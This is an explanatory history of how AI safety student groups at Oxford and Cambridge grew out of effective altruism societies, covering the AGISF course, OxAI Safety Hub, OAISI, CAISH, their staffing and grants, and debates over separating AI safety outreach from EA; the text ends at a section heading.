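# The founding of AI safety student groups at Oxford and Cambridge

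## What were effective altruism societies at Oxford and Cambridge doing about AI before 2022?

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research or governance. In 2022 organisers at Oxford and Cambridge set up groups devoted to it alone. Until then most university activity on the subject took place in effective altruism societies, which treated AI as one cause among several. The Cambridge society also produced the reading course that many later groups used.

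Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its student society at Oxford, EA Oxford, speaks of tackling "the world's most pressing problems". That phrase doesn't specify the problems, and people in the movement have worked on anything from wild animal welfare to mental health. They took up AI partly because the possible harm was so large. AI systems that exceeded human abilities while pursuing aims their designers never intended might cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Very few people were working to prevent this, and EA gives extra weight to neglected problems.

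Many in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists think extinction is even worse than the deaths alone would make it, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism, since a disaster within a few decades would harm people already alive.

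Universities were an obvious place for field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in a research field rather than doing the research, because students are still choosing their careers. EA societies were already equipped for this. The Oxford society's profile, under the name Oxford University Effective Altruism, gave its main goals as helping students into high-impact careers and providing a lively social life. EA Oxford's *Week 7 a history of effective altruism*, an event notice from the pandemic years, describes an ordinary week: co-working from one o'clock with committee members available to chat, a drop-in discussion at five, and then a visiting speaker and free pizza.

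New members usually joined through an introductory course, which EA societies call a fellowship. An advertisement for one, Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Effective Altruism Oxford's Arete Fellowship* (2026), describes six weeks of seminars, each with up to two hours of reading and exercises followed by a 90-minute small-group discussion. AI safety is one topic, along with effective charities, the moral status of animals and future generations, and careers. The society was already running a similar introductory fellowship by about 2020, followed by a more advanced one. In early 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central support body, expanded its help for the Oxford group and put the introductory material online, according to its *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021).

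### AI at Oxford

Evidence of AI-specific activity at Oxford is thin. The clearest example is a reading group that EA Oxford ran in about spring 2020 on AI governance (the rules, policies and institutions that steer how people build and use AI). Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI had put together the syllabus, which covered nine topics with two or three readings each. Members spent around two hours a week on the reading, wrote their thoughts in a shared document and then talked for an hour on a call.

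Five people, including the organiser, came to the group nearly every week, and perhaps ten came at some point. The organiser had recruited from graduates of the advanced fellowship and, being new to the material and wary of the risks, had not advertised more widely. One participant decided against a career in AI governance, which the organiser counted as a success. Some of the others kept meeting to present papers.

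A group like this works when its members start with roughly the same knowledge, and an Oxford project in 2017 struggled because its members did not. Two members of the effective altruism society, frustrated that it offered introductory events, socials and fundraising but little serious research, recruited a team to decide where a £10,000 grant would do the most good. Sittler and Jacob L write in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that they deliberately admitted some beginners and planned to bring them up to speed with short presentations and selected reading, but that with one exception people stayed at the level at which they had arrived. Four of the nine dropped out, and no more than ten people attended the announcement of the final decision. The project was not about AI, but organisers at Cambridge later had the same difficulty when they tried to teach AI safety.

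### The Cambridge discussion group and Ngo's curriculum

Cambridge had a technical seminar on AI safety by October 2017, when Beth Barnes of the university's Computer Laboratory led a session (Talks.cam, *Engineering Safe AI seminar group*, 2017). Sessions began with a short presentation of a paper from OpenAI, DeepMind or academia, followed by discussion and free pizza. Talks.cam advertised the seminar to anyone with a basic understanding of machine learning and didn't mention effective altruism. The seminar lasted at least into 2019, and that winter's programme included sessions on "Embedded Agency" (the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about) and on measuring an AI system's unwanted side effects (Talks.cam, *Engineering Safe AI*).

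By November 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group of this kind. Dewi Erwan, an organiser at EA Cambridge, thought it served nobody very well. It was unclear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning, and because there was no introduction, keen newcomers tended to come once and not return. Regular members had large and random gaps in their knowledge, while the most expert learned little from the discussions. Erwan compared the situation to that of a physicist urging people to take up quantum mechanics in a world without physics degrees.

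He was discussing this with Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind who had joined OpenAI's policy team by the end of 2021. Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The first round ran from January to March 2021 with ten participants, all leaders of local AI safety groups in various countries. Ngo led one cohort of five and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, led the other. The aim was to test the material and train people who could lead discussions in later rounds.

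### A week of the course

Each week participants did about two and a half hours of reading and exercises on their own. They then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator, who worked from a guide with discussion prompts. Facilitators kept the discussion on track and supplied context that the readings lacked, rather than lecturing. Some began by having participants write their own questions and vote on which to discuss.

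In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (October 2021), Ngo listed four core readings for the opening week on AGI. The first two, a 15-minute piece by Nate Soares and a 20-minute extract from Ngo's own writing, discussed what general intelligence might mean in a machine. The third was "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods using a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human insight. Ngo saw a safety implication: people may know less about how a system thinks if they design less of it by hand. The last reading summarised a forecast based on the computing power needed to train a neural network as large as a human brain. According to the forecast, such networks would probably be trained to do highly impactful tasks within four decades, though the uncertainty was wide. Participants then chose one of two exercises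 and brought their answers to the discussion.

The second week distinguished two ways training could go wrong. Designers may fail to write down a goal that captures what they want (the problem of outer alignment), or the system may learn a different goal even though the one they wrote down was right (inner alignment). The third week covered how these failures might lead to catastrophe. The next three covered technical remedies, such as learning from human feedback and looking inside neural networks to see how they work, and another covered governance. Ngo meant the course to be accessible to people from a wide range of backgrounds, and it offered an optional introduction to machine learning before the first week.

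### The summer of 2021

EA Cambridge opened the second round to the public in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received around 260 (his own figures differ slightly), which he attributed partly to lockdowns. The society accepted 168 participants and 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK, and ran everything online.

To address the old problem of mixed levels, Erwan ranked applicants by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, then divided the ranking into blocks of fifteen. A scheduling program split each block into three cohorts by availability. The cohorts held discussions for seven weeks in July and August, alongside five talks by researchers and two online socials. Afterwards, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. Participants interested in governance had a different final three weeks,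 which by early 2022 had grown into a separate track with eight weeks of readings, described in *AI Governance Course*.

About 120 participants, or 71 per cent, attended at least three-quarters of their discussions, which is good for a free online course that carried no credit. In feedback forms, participants gave the programme 8.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it to a friend. They rated the facilitators 8.4, the discussions 7.8, the readings 7.5 and the exercises 5.7. Many people skipped the exercises because facilitators never asked about them.

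On average, participants put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5 per cent before the course and 68 per cent after it. Most thought the course was two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

These numbers may overstate the course's effect. Only 83 people filled in the form, just under half of those accepted, and people who enjoyed a course are more likely to answer a survey about it. Participants gave both career estimates at the end, so they gave the "before" figure from memory. Erwan's reason for this was that applicants might exaggerate their commitment to get a place, but people who have just finished a course they liked may also underrate how committed they already were. There was no comparison group, and people who intend to work in AI safety may not end up doing so. Participants who already gave themselves better than even odds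 of an AI safety career were also familiar with the subject, so the course may have done more to speed up people who were half-persuaded than to find new ones.

Of those who answered, 42 per cent were more worried about AI after the course, 49 per cent reported no change and 5 per cent were less worried. Some of those who were more worried said they had not realised how few people worked on the problem, or how few concrete routes to safety existed. Participants often remained confused about inner and outer alignment, which the course had introduced in its second week and which much of the later material assumed they understood.

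Erwan published a long list of his own mistakes. Many came from running a programme for nearly 200 people without a proper team. The application form asked vague, open questions, so he probably turned away good candidates who wrote short answers. The scheduling website didn't work for anyone in India. He announced the details of the final projects only around week six, and a talk on how research leads to practical change came after people had done most of their project work. The socials drew about ten people each, although participants named personal connections as one of the main benefits. Some cohorts thrived while others lost all their participants, and he thought the programme had faded out without a real ending.

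The course presented the case for worrying about AI, and he also wondered whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments on both sides. He thought many participants might do more good in another field. He was unsure whether such a course should be global or local. Meeting in person probably conveyed the ideas more faithfully and left a community behind, but most cities had too few interested people and capable facilitators to run even one well-matched cohort.

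For the third round, from January to March 2022, EA Cambridge kept the course online by default, with in-person cohorts where there were enough participants, and offered each facilitator £800, as announced in *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*. It also offered its materials and advice to anyone who wanted to run the course at their own university.

In mid-2022 an organiser at Georgia Tech wrote in *AI safety university groups* that they knew of nine universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, that had run the alignment course in the preceding semester. The organiser put the number of EA university groups worldwide at more than 80, but knew of only 16 student groups of any kind with significant AI safety activity, meaning something like a course on the AGISF model. (The accompanying list has 17 entries.) Fourteen of the listed groups were EA societies, one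 of them paired with an AI safety group at MIT. The three exceptions included a new group at Oxford, the OxAI Safety Hub. By November 2022 the organiser's estimate of groups with significant AI safety activity had risen to about 30.

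## How was Oxford's AI safety group founded, and how did it become the Oxford AI Safety Initiative?

In January 2022, organisers at Oxford launched the OxAI Safety Hub within a student society, the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society (OxAI). The hub was a student group for technical AI safety, the branch of AI safety that studies how to build and train AI systems safely.

The organisations that came out of it have confusingly similar names. AI Safety Hub, without the "Ox", grew up around the student group later in 2022 but was a separate organisation with its own director and funding. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) dates from summer 2024, when the safety team left OxAI and became independent. Its members pronounce the name "oh-ay-see". OAISI is separate from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute.

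### Inside the student AI society

OxAI catered to people interested in AI for any reason, and students could join without having heard of effective altruism. In a recruiting leaflet, it advertised talks, study groups and workshops, including recent ones on statistical learning and AI ethics. Its members had also written software that generated levels for Beat Saber, a virtual-reality rhythm game.

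Even so, some people at the time saw the safety group as an EA project. In early 2022 an organiser of an American EA group credited EA Oxford with starting the club and praised its list of guest speakers. The Georgia Tech list, however, did not count the club as an EA society.

Julia Karbing, who ran EA Oxford for a year after graduating, was raising money for student research projects in AI safety by June 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded £10,540 (about $11,622) to Catherine Brewer, a student organiser, to support the OxAI Safety Hub. It classed the grant as part of its work on "growing and empowering the EA community". The conversion implies a rate of about $1.10 to the pound, so the grant probably dates from autumn 2022, when sterling was unusually weak.

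None of this shows that EA Oxford ran or funded the club. The organisers say they launched it as part of an AI group rather than an EA group. Most likely, people who knew each other through effective altruism did much of the work and deliberately set the club up outside an EA group.

Karbing and Brewer had both studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, although the group they worked on was meant for students with technical backgrounds. Brewer spent a summer as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, after or possibly while organising the group, and joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team in July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Catherine Brewer*.

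### The organisers' account of their first months

In September 2022 the organisers published *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, a short post on what they had learnt. By then they had run speaker events, socials, several cohorts of AGISF and supervised student research projects, which they called Labs. They thought the work had gone "pretty well" and offered their approach as a model for other universities. Much of the post was about the advantages of starting from an AI society.

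Their working objective had been to get more people with technical skills, and more capable people, into AI safety research careers. They said in a footnote that they were reconsidering this objective and didn't necessarily endorse it, but were reporting what they had actually used.

The organisers later added a notice at the top of the post saying that they no longer endorsed everything in it and had changed their objectives and thinking significantly. They also withdrew the longer document that the post summarised, which had contained most of their reasoning and recommendations.

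The notice doesn't specify which claims they had abandoned. They may have changed their minds about whom to recruit, how to recruit them, or what the group was for. The post is still good evidence of what the founders thought after two terms and a summer, but other organisers should be careful about treating it as settled advice from Oxford.

### AI Safety Hub

The notice also listed an Oxford contact address at AI Safety Hub. The student group and the new organisation evidently stayed close for a while, even though funders had begun to treat them separately.

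In June 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism grantmaker EA Funds, awarded Karbing $60,000 for paid internships in which Oxford students could try supervised AI safety research, according to the fund's managers (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). These internships later became AI Safety Hub's main programme. The fund also awarded $316,000 that month to SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with established ones. Caleb Parikh, one of the managers, explained that junior researchers had very few opportunities to try this kind of work when SERI MATS began. The Oxford internships addressed the same shortage on a smaller scale.

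Karbing also won a place in the 2022 intake of the Century Fellowship, a two-year Open Philanthropy programme for people early in their careers who want to work on problems that could affect the long-term future. She used the fellowship to start AI Safety Hub. Several others in her intake had also run student groups, including EA groups at Stanford and Columbia.

Two further grants from Open Philanthropy, totalling $203,959, paid for AI Safety Hub's initial development and let it hire several contractors. Open Philanthropy described the Hub as a new organisation that would work on "movement building in the AI safety field", a broader task than running a club at one university. At least some of this support came in September 2022, the month of the organisers' post. Open Philanthropy later gave £37,359 (about $47,359) for the Safety Labs programme, which matched students with mentors. The programme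 eventually moved to London and became LASR Labs.

Student societies usually change their officers every year, which makes it hard for them to employ contractors or manage paid research placements. A director with two years of funding could do both, which may explain why this work needed its own organisation. But neither Karbing nor the funder gave this reason, and the separation seems to have happened gradually as each grant arrived.

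Karbing and AI Safety Hub received about $311,000 from these grants, not counting her fellowship, which is more than 25 times the grant to Brewer for the student group. Most of the $311,000 came from Open Philanthropy, and the Long-Term Future Fund was not a fully independent source. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of that fund's money in 2022, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked for Open Philanthropy.

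The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects of this kind. Bergal and colleagues estimated that they would have rejected 28 per cent of their earlier 2022 grants under the new standard. They didn't say whether Karbing's was among them, but someone trying to start the same organisation a year later would have found it harder to raise money.

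### Leaving the AI society

The student group stayed in OxAI after AI Safety Hub became a separate organisation. By summer 2024 its team was called OxAI Safety and Governance, which reflected a wider scope than the technical group its founders had set out to run. OAISI kept that scope when it replaced the team. It supports both technical and governance work because it considers AI safety a "sociotechnical issue", one that depends on institutions as well as engineering.

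The team left OxAI in summer 2024 to form OAISI. In explaining the decision, OAISI said it thought Oxford's AI safety community would benefit from an organisation "specifically trying to support research and education in AI safety". It also thought many people at Oxford could do good work in the field but hadn't yet encountered it or weren't working on it.

OAISI's two aims follow from these beliefs. It tries to make people already in the field more productive and to improve their conversations and projects with one another. It also introduces new people to the field, mainly Oxford students, and helps them build their skills.

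The word "specifically" probably explains most of the split. OxAI's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone and that anyone can learn about it. In June 2025, Oxford SU, the students' union, listed eleven officer posts for OxAI, including leads for entrepreneurship, for events and media, and for sponsorships and careers. Only one was for safety and governance. A safety team within OxAI has to share the society's name and attention with largely unrelated activities. OAISI made no complaint about OxAI, though, and there is no sign of a quarrel.

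That officer list also shows that OxAI kept a safety and governance post for about a year after the team left. Its "Labs Team Lead" title could also cause confusion, but OxAI had its own technical projects, so the title doesn't imply a connection with the safety Labs.

OxAI continued without the team. In May 2026 it held a day-long conference on frontier AI with Oxford's Saïd Business School. Its announcement, *Oxford Frontier AI Forum*, described OxAI as the UK's largest AI society.

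The Oxford group chose to be part of an AI society from the start, and it left that society in 2024. The split is sometimes easy to mistake for a break with effective altruism (EA), because many AI safety groups elsewhere began in EA societies.

### From a student committee to paid staff

Nick Marsh, who worked on strategy, and Gracie Green, who ran operations, co-founded OAISI. Rohan Selva-Radov, a second-year undergraduate, was president by the time OAISI listed both as previous members on one version of its committee page. On another version, it listed Marsh as an adviser. He was a computer science and philosophy student on leave to work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress.

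In its first academic year, the new group ran introductory talks and fellowships, and then a machine learning bootcamp, reading groups and weekly dinners for researchers. Open Philanthropy granted it £14,500 for access to a shared office in Oxford, and a second grant brought the total to £23,575 by September 2025, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy classed this support as building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, whereas it had classed the 2022 grant to Brewer as EA community-building.

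In June 2025 OAISI published a job advert, *Operations manager*, announcing that it was "hiring our first employee". The full-time manager would handle daily operations and finances, coordinate fellowships and events, and oversee publicity, working closely with the leadership committee. OAISI asked for experience of running events and community programmes. It preferred but did not require prior knowledge of AI risk, presumably because it could find people with that knowledge among its own members.

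By February 2026 OAISI had a programme manager, Juliana Eberschlag, a philosophy graduate from Queen's University in Canada. She handled operations, community building and programme design, so her job overlapped heavily with the advertised role, though the title was different. James Lester, a master's student in economics, had become president. He became concerned about extreme risks from AI in 2022, through the effective altruism community at Cambridge. People were still coming to the Oxford group through effective altruism, although the group had never been part of an EA society.

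The committee had also become older. Under Selva-Radov it included a first-year undergraduate and several more advanced students. By February 2026 the only undergraduate listed was Selva-Radov, who was now an adviser. The others listed were Lester, a doctoral student, a recent graduate and Eberschlag.

A small change to OAISI's "About" page fits this pattern. OAISI had argued there that the AI safety community at Oxford, "particularly at the undergraduate level", would benefit from a dedicated organisation. By February 2026 it had removed the quoted phrase but kept the rest of the sentence.

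OAISI may simply have stopped singling out undergraduates once it was also running events for experienced researchers. Both versions name Oxford students as the main people it hopes to introduce to the field, and the later one offers advice to students starting their summer vacation. In 2026 OAISI described itself as "a community of students and researchers".

OAISI says in the later page's FAQ that it focuses mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It had already called such risks possibly "the defining issue of our time" on an earlier home page.

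OAISI recommends that newcomers take AI Safety Fundamentals, which the training organisation BlueDot Impact runs as the successor to AGISF. It suggests that people who already know the basics apply to research programmes such as MARS, which the Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs.

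## How was the Cambridge AI Safety Hub founded, and who ran it?

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) began in September 2022, the same month the Oxford organisers published their post about the OxAI Safety Hub. Cambridge already had EA Cambridge and its worldwide AGISF course, but a student could finish that course online without meeting anyone nearby who worked on AI safety.

The people who ran the course also moved on, and in 2022 they founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism", according to its *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment*. The same team had run a course on alternative proteins, which replace meat and other animal products. BlueDot Impact said in its announcement that the team had created the new organisation to focus solely on courses.

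BlueDot Impact moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. By then it had raised $71 million and had a staff of 20, and more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, by its own count. It now says it started as "reading groups" in Cambridge, which is an understatement because the 2021 course was worldwide.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) took on the local work. Cambridge had a high concentration of AI safety researchers, particularly in the lab of David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the university. A local group could introduce students to these researchers and find them projects. On its mission page, CAISH described its approach to technical research as "getting more people to do it, and doing it ourselves", and said its members included full-time Cambridge researchers. Its home page also mentions policy research, which may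 have been a later addition, as governance was at Oxford.

This explanation of why Cambridge needed another group is partly a reconstruction, because there is no known founders' account like the Oxford post. It is also unclear who the founders were. They may have come from EA Cambridge, which certainly had ties to CAISH. Open Philanthropy paid £21,200 (about $25,239) to Cambridge Effective Altruism for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme that paired students with experienced supervisors. This was probably the research programme that CAISH ran in its first year. The payment doesn't show who started CAISH, though, because a new group without a bank account might well ask an established society to receive a grant. There is no comparable sign of a link to the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, another local group concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

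### One full-time organiser

Until summer 2023, Hannah Erlebach was CAISH's only full-time organiser, though volunteers presumably helped. In that first year the group ran two machine learning bootcamps, a set of supervised research projects, and introductory reading groups based on the AGISF curriculum.

In July 2023 she was stepping down to work on other things, and she advertised for a person or group to take over in September. Applicants had until 21 July, and she hoped for decisions by early August.

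If nobody suitable had applied in time, CAISH would have started the academic year, when student groups do much of their recruiting, without a full-time organiser. Many student societies avoid this problem by choosing next year's officers from this year's members. CAISH apparently had no deputy ready to take over, since Erlebach was searching publicly a few weeks before the start date. But the job was full-time, so few members could have taken it while they were still studying.

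The search also gave the funder a large say in who would run the group. Candidates applied through Open Philanthropy's University Organiser Fellowship, which pays people to run university groups, and Erlebach referred anyone who couldn't meet the deadline to a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. Even a candidate favoured by Erlebach or CAISH's members would have struggled to run the hub full-time without the fellowship.

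Some of CAISH's resources did not depend on Erlebach. Any competent organiser could reuse the reading list, Krueger's lab was part of the university, and members could work and meet at the Meridian Office in central Cambridge. A successor would mainly have had to replace her time and her knowledge of the people involved. CAISH survived the handover, but it is unclear who ran it in the 2023–24 academic year.

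### Two staff and a search for a third

By early 2025 CAISH had two full-time staff and wanted a third. In its application form, *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*, it claimed to have built "one of the UK's most active AI safety talent pipelines" with a staff of two. The new hire would join the leadership team, probably as a co-director or deputy director, on a salary of roughly £45,000 to £56,000.

The initial contract would run from about March to either June, according to Harrison in *Apply what I love about AI safety fieldbuilding at Cambridge*, or August, according to the application form. CAISH thought the person could very likely stay for another academic year and strongly preferred candidates who would. It probably could not promise a longer contract because it did not yet have the money for the following year.

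Harrison had been a co-director for about six months, after considering technical research and software engineering. The post was an advertisement, so it focused on the positive side of the work. Harrison enjoyed its variety, the chance to build a network quickly, and a "gentle intensity" that made Cambridge less intimidating than Berkeley, the Californian centre of AI safety work.

Harrison also said that CAISH's directors could run whatever programme they thought would do the most good, with almost no constraints, and that very few places offered this freedom. Directors helped choose which researchers became mentors on CAISH's programmes, for example, and Harrison argued that they often shaped the field more than an individual researcher could. This freedom probably helped CAISH to recruit, but it also meant that the group's direction still depended heavily on one or two people, and a new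 director could drop a programme that the last one had valued.

CAISH was hiring again that summer. It wanted a technical programme manager for six to twelve months, at £50,000 to £56,000 a year pro rata (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025, *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership*). The manager would help run CAISH's mentored research programme, MARS, and a programme for visiting researchers, and would design workshops for students and professionals. CAISH intended to renew the contract if the person did well. It may still have been trying to fill the post it had advertised in February, or it may have been replacing someone who had left.

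Applicants could send questions about the July job to Sambhav Maheshwari, who was a co-director of CAISH and ran MARS. He has since become a research associate at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to IAPS's *Sambhav Maheshwari*. It is unclear who leads CAISH in 2026.

### Meridian and the grants

CAISH's staff worked for Meridian Impact CIC. A CIC, or community interest company, is a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community, and the law restricts how they can use their assets. Meridian also gave CAISH operational support, so its staff of two didn't have to run a payroll or an office. By July 2025 CAISH described itself as "housed under Meridian Cambridge".

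The company dates from 30 September 2021, a year before CAISH. Companies House, the UK's register of companies, lists Dewi Erwan Humphreys as a director from that day. He is almost certainly the Dewi Erwan who organised EA Cambridge's AGISF course. The company may have started as EA Cambridge's legal body and taken the Meridian name later, which would explain why he was a director from the beginning. Either way, the company that employed CAISH's staff had roots in EA Cambridge, although CAISH was a separate group.

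The two groups also remained neighbours. EA Cambridge, CAISH and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, which works to prevent dangerous disease outbreaks, have all advertised events on Meridian's calendar on the events website Luma. By July 2025, more than 100 researchers, technologists and founders were working on AI safety, biosecurity and related problems from the Meridian hub. CAISH warned job applicants that the office, on the second floor of a building without lift access, would be difficult for people with limited mobility.

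Most of the known money came from Open Philanthropy. In September 2024 it awarded Meridian £704,607 (about $940,287) over three years for events, programmes, office expenses and salaries, according to Good Ventures' *Meridian*. It also first announced a separate grant to CAISH of £164,884 (about $209,765) for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats and salaries, but did not say how long the money was meant to last. If it was for one year, two salaries at the rates CAISH advertised in early 2025 would have used more than half of it, before employer's taxes and pension contributions.

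Open Philanthropy updated the grant amount in May 2025, but the new figures are inconsistent. Its *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* now gives £298,384, or about $589,903, which implies an exchange rate of nearly $1.98 to the pound. Open Philanthropy had converted the original grant at about $1.27.

The £298,384 is most likely a second award, with the dollar figure covering both. The two sterling amounts add up to £463,268, or about $589,400 at the original exchange rate, only about $500 less than the published figure. If £298,384 is instead the total, the dollar figure is wrong. CAISH therefore received at least £298,384 and probably £463,268.

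Even the lower figure is more than twelve times what Open Philanthropy had given OAISI by September 2025, partly because CAISH had salaries to pay and OAISI had only just begun to hire. CAISH also had more resources than its own grants show, because Meridian's grant helped pay for the space and support it used.

### Is CAISH a student group?

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) calls itself "a network of students and professionals", and Open Philanthropy describes it in nearly the same words. On the Cambridge students' union website, CAISH advertises courses, social events and discussions of papers with guests from DeepMind and the university. It describes itself there as bringing together "students, researchers, and professionals", which shows that students can take part but not that they are in charge.

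The leadership jobs of 2025 were ordinary full-time posts. CAISH did not require candidates to be at the university, and for the programme manager it considered two or more years of relevant experience helpful, which most undergraduates would not have. Maheshwari's degrees are from Claremont McKenna College in California. Harrison, a Canadian, had moved to Britain and worked at CAISH full-time. A company employed the staff, who, unlike most student officers, could stay as long as there was money and they did the job well.

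CAISH also recruited well beyond the university. Harrison said that its programmes were for "both Cambridge students and global talent", and its weekly socials were open to professionals. But students remained central to its work. The programme manager was expected to attract Cambridge students to careers in AI safety, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy was willing to consider CAISH's next leader for a fellowship for university organisers. CAISH also had access to the university's teaching rooms. Edward Young, who had supervised Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics and neuroscience, gave lectures on large language models at the Engineering Department in partnership with CAISH, according to *Edward Young*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy.

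By 2025, CAISH was a small non-profit organisation. Many of the people who came to its events were students, but "student group" is a misleading description of the people who ran them. The label may have fitted better in 2022 and 2023, although even then the main organiser worked full-time.

At Oxford, the student group and Julia Karbing's AI Safety Hub had become separate organisations. CAISH kept its introductory courses and its research programme under the same directors, so a student who finished a reading group could apply for a research project without leaving the organisation.

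## Why did organisers separate AI safety from effective altruism societies?

The Oxford organisers explained their reasons in a September 2022 post that they later partly disowned. They wrote that launching inside an AI society had worked well. Publicity aimed at people interested in AI had reached a much larger technical audience than earlier publicity aimed at people interested in EA or longtermism. They had also found it "surprisingly easy" to interest people in AI safety without appealing to either idea.

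Between 24 and 73 people came to each of the group's nine speaker events, and on average 69 per cent of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Sixty-five people signed up for AGISF, 57 per cent of whom had a STEM background. At least two people who came to the events that spring were on a machine learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, by the summer. Neither had encountered AI safety or EA before the events.

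That is a good turnout for a new student group, but the organisers published no figures for the earlier EA events, so it is hard to say how much larger the new audience was. The two efforts also took place at different times, probably with different speakers and budgets, and EA Oxford had spent part of the preceding two years under pandemic restrictions. The new group had both a different message and a host society full of people who already liked AI. EA Oxford might have drawn many of the same students if it had advertised the same talks to computer scientists. Some of the result is close to true by definition, since a group that advertises to people interested in AI will attract more of them than one that advertises to people interested in charity.

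The claim that students didn't need an EA pitch is better supported because it doesn't require a comparison. Dozens of people came to hear about AI safety from a group that wasn't promoting EA, though some of them probably already knew about EA.

The organisers also thought their events had less diversity of thought because people "interested in AI" were a self-selecting audience, and they said they were working on this. A lack of diversity matters more for an AI safety group than for most technical clubs, because members have to judge how dangerous the technology is as well as how it works, and people who come because they enjoy AI may share assumptions about it.

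### Did the AI label bring in more people?

From February to April 2022, Georgia Tech's EA group ran AGISF for 33 participants, about 30 of whom had no previous contact with it. The organisers had publicised the course through university mailing lists and offered a free copy of *Human Compatible*, a book about AI risk, to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. One organiser concluded that courses like this reach many people whom general EA outreach would miss.

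That is probably right, but it isn't an argument for a separate group, because an EA group ran the course. The EA group was also only about six months old when the course began, so most students had had little chance to come across it. An equally good course at Oxford or Cambridge, where the EA societies were well established, would probably have attracted more students who already knew of those societies.

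The average computer science student wouldn't associate the words "effective altruism" with computers, so running the activities under an AI safety name could help with marketing. But the Georgia Tech organiser didn't think the name "matters that much overall" either. If so, an EA society could get most of the benefit by advertising an AI course to the right mailing lists.

Kuhan Jeyapragasan thought the difference was much bigger. He had led the EA student group at Stanford and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and then helped to set up MIT AI Alignment. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (Jeyapragasan, 2023), he reported that AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar amounts of outreach. The ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with strong results in international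 competitions or significant research experience joined the AI programmes, but very few such students joined the EA ones.

This is better evidence than Oxford's, because both programmes recruited at the same university in the same year with comparable effort. But in November 2022, ChatGPT came out and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX embarrassed the EA movement. Interest in AI was rising quickly while EA's reputation was falling, and Jeyapragasan mentioned both developments. A ratio measured that year therefore probably overstates what changing the name would have achieved at Oxford in January 2022.

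Application numbers are also weak evidence of what people do next. Georgia Tech later had a separate AI safety group, whose introductory course drew more than 160 applications in 2024–25. But Yixiong and Parv estimated in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025) that fewer than 20 per cent of participants became engaged members. A co-founder of an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia found strong interest but was "not seeing much action", according to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Neither group had a comparable figure for an EA society, which may well lose just as many of its newcomers.

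### Room for different motives

*Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) gave three reasons for a dedicated group: a more focused mission, a different pitch, and a "bigger tent" that allowed for varying motivations. One student may enjoy the technical problems, another may be frightened for their family, and a third may want to protect future generations. All three can do useful AI safety research, but an EA society has most to offer the third.

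Later experience at Harvard and MIT gave this some support. Organisers there listed outreach about the technically interesting parts of the problem, rather than its altruistic importance, among the things that had worked (*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*). Jeyapragasan's impression, which did not come from a survey, was that a large portion of the people working full-time on existential risk from AI, perhaps the majority, were not motivated mainly by impartial altruism. If that is roughly true, it would be odd to recruit for the field by teaching altruism first.

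He also saw that the argument might fail, because strong ethical commitments might matter more than he thought when people make lasting career changes. Someone who wants to reduce the risk to themselves may work out that one extra researcher hardly changes it, and do something else.

Students drawn to AI safety by its technical puzzles may find equally good ones at a company that is making AI more powerful. People who replied to Jeyapragasan knew recent graduates interested in safety who were applying for jobs in both safety and ordinary AI development, and others who had gone into ordinary development because they couldn't or wouldn't find safety work. Jeyapragasan suspected that by 2023 there was so much excitement about AI that student groups could add little to it. Stanford's new group was meant to be broad, but the plan still included selecting students with decent levels of altruism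 and responsibility.

Stanford's EA organisers created that group in spring 2022 partly to protect the EA society. According to Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* (2022), the society had been running more and more AI events, and some members had begun to feel that it was only about AI and had no space for other causes. Moving the AI activities to the new group would let the society go back to comparing causes.

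Separation would also let organisers approach students without the EA association. Many people the organisers had never met came to the society's Monday dinners after an email about an AI speaker. Some of them were interested in AI safety and had heard of the introductory EA fellowship, but had decided not to apply. They are better evidence for separation than the students at Georgia Tech, most of whom may never have heard of EA.

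### Were EA societies a poor place to train researchers?

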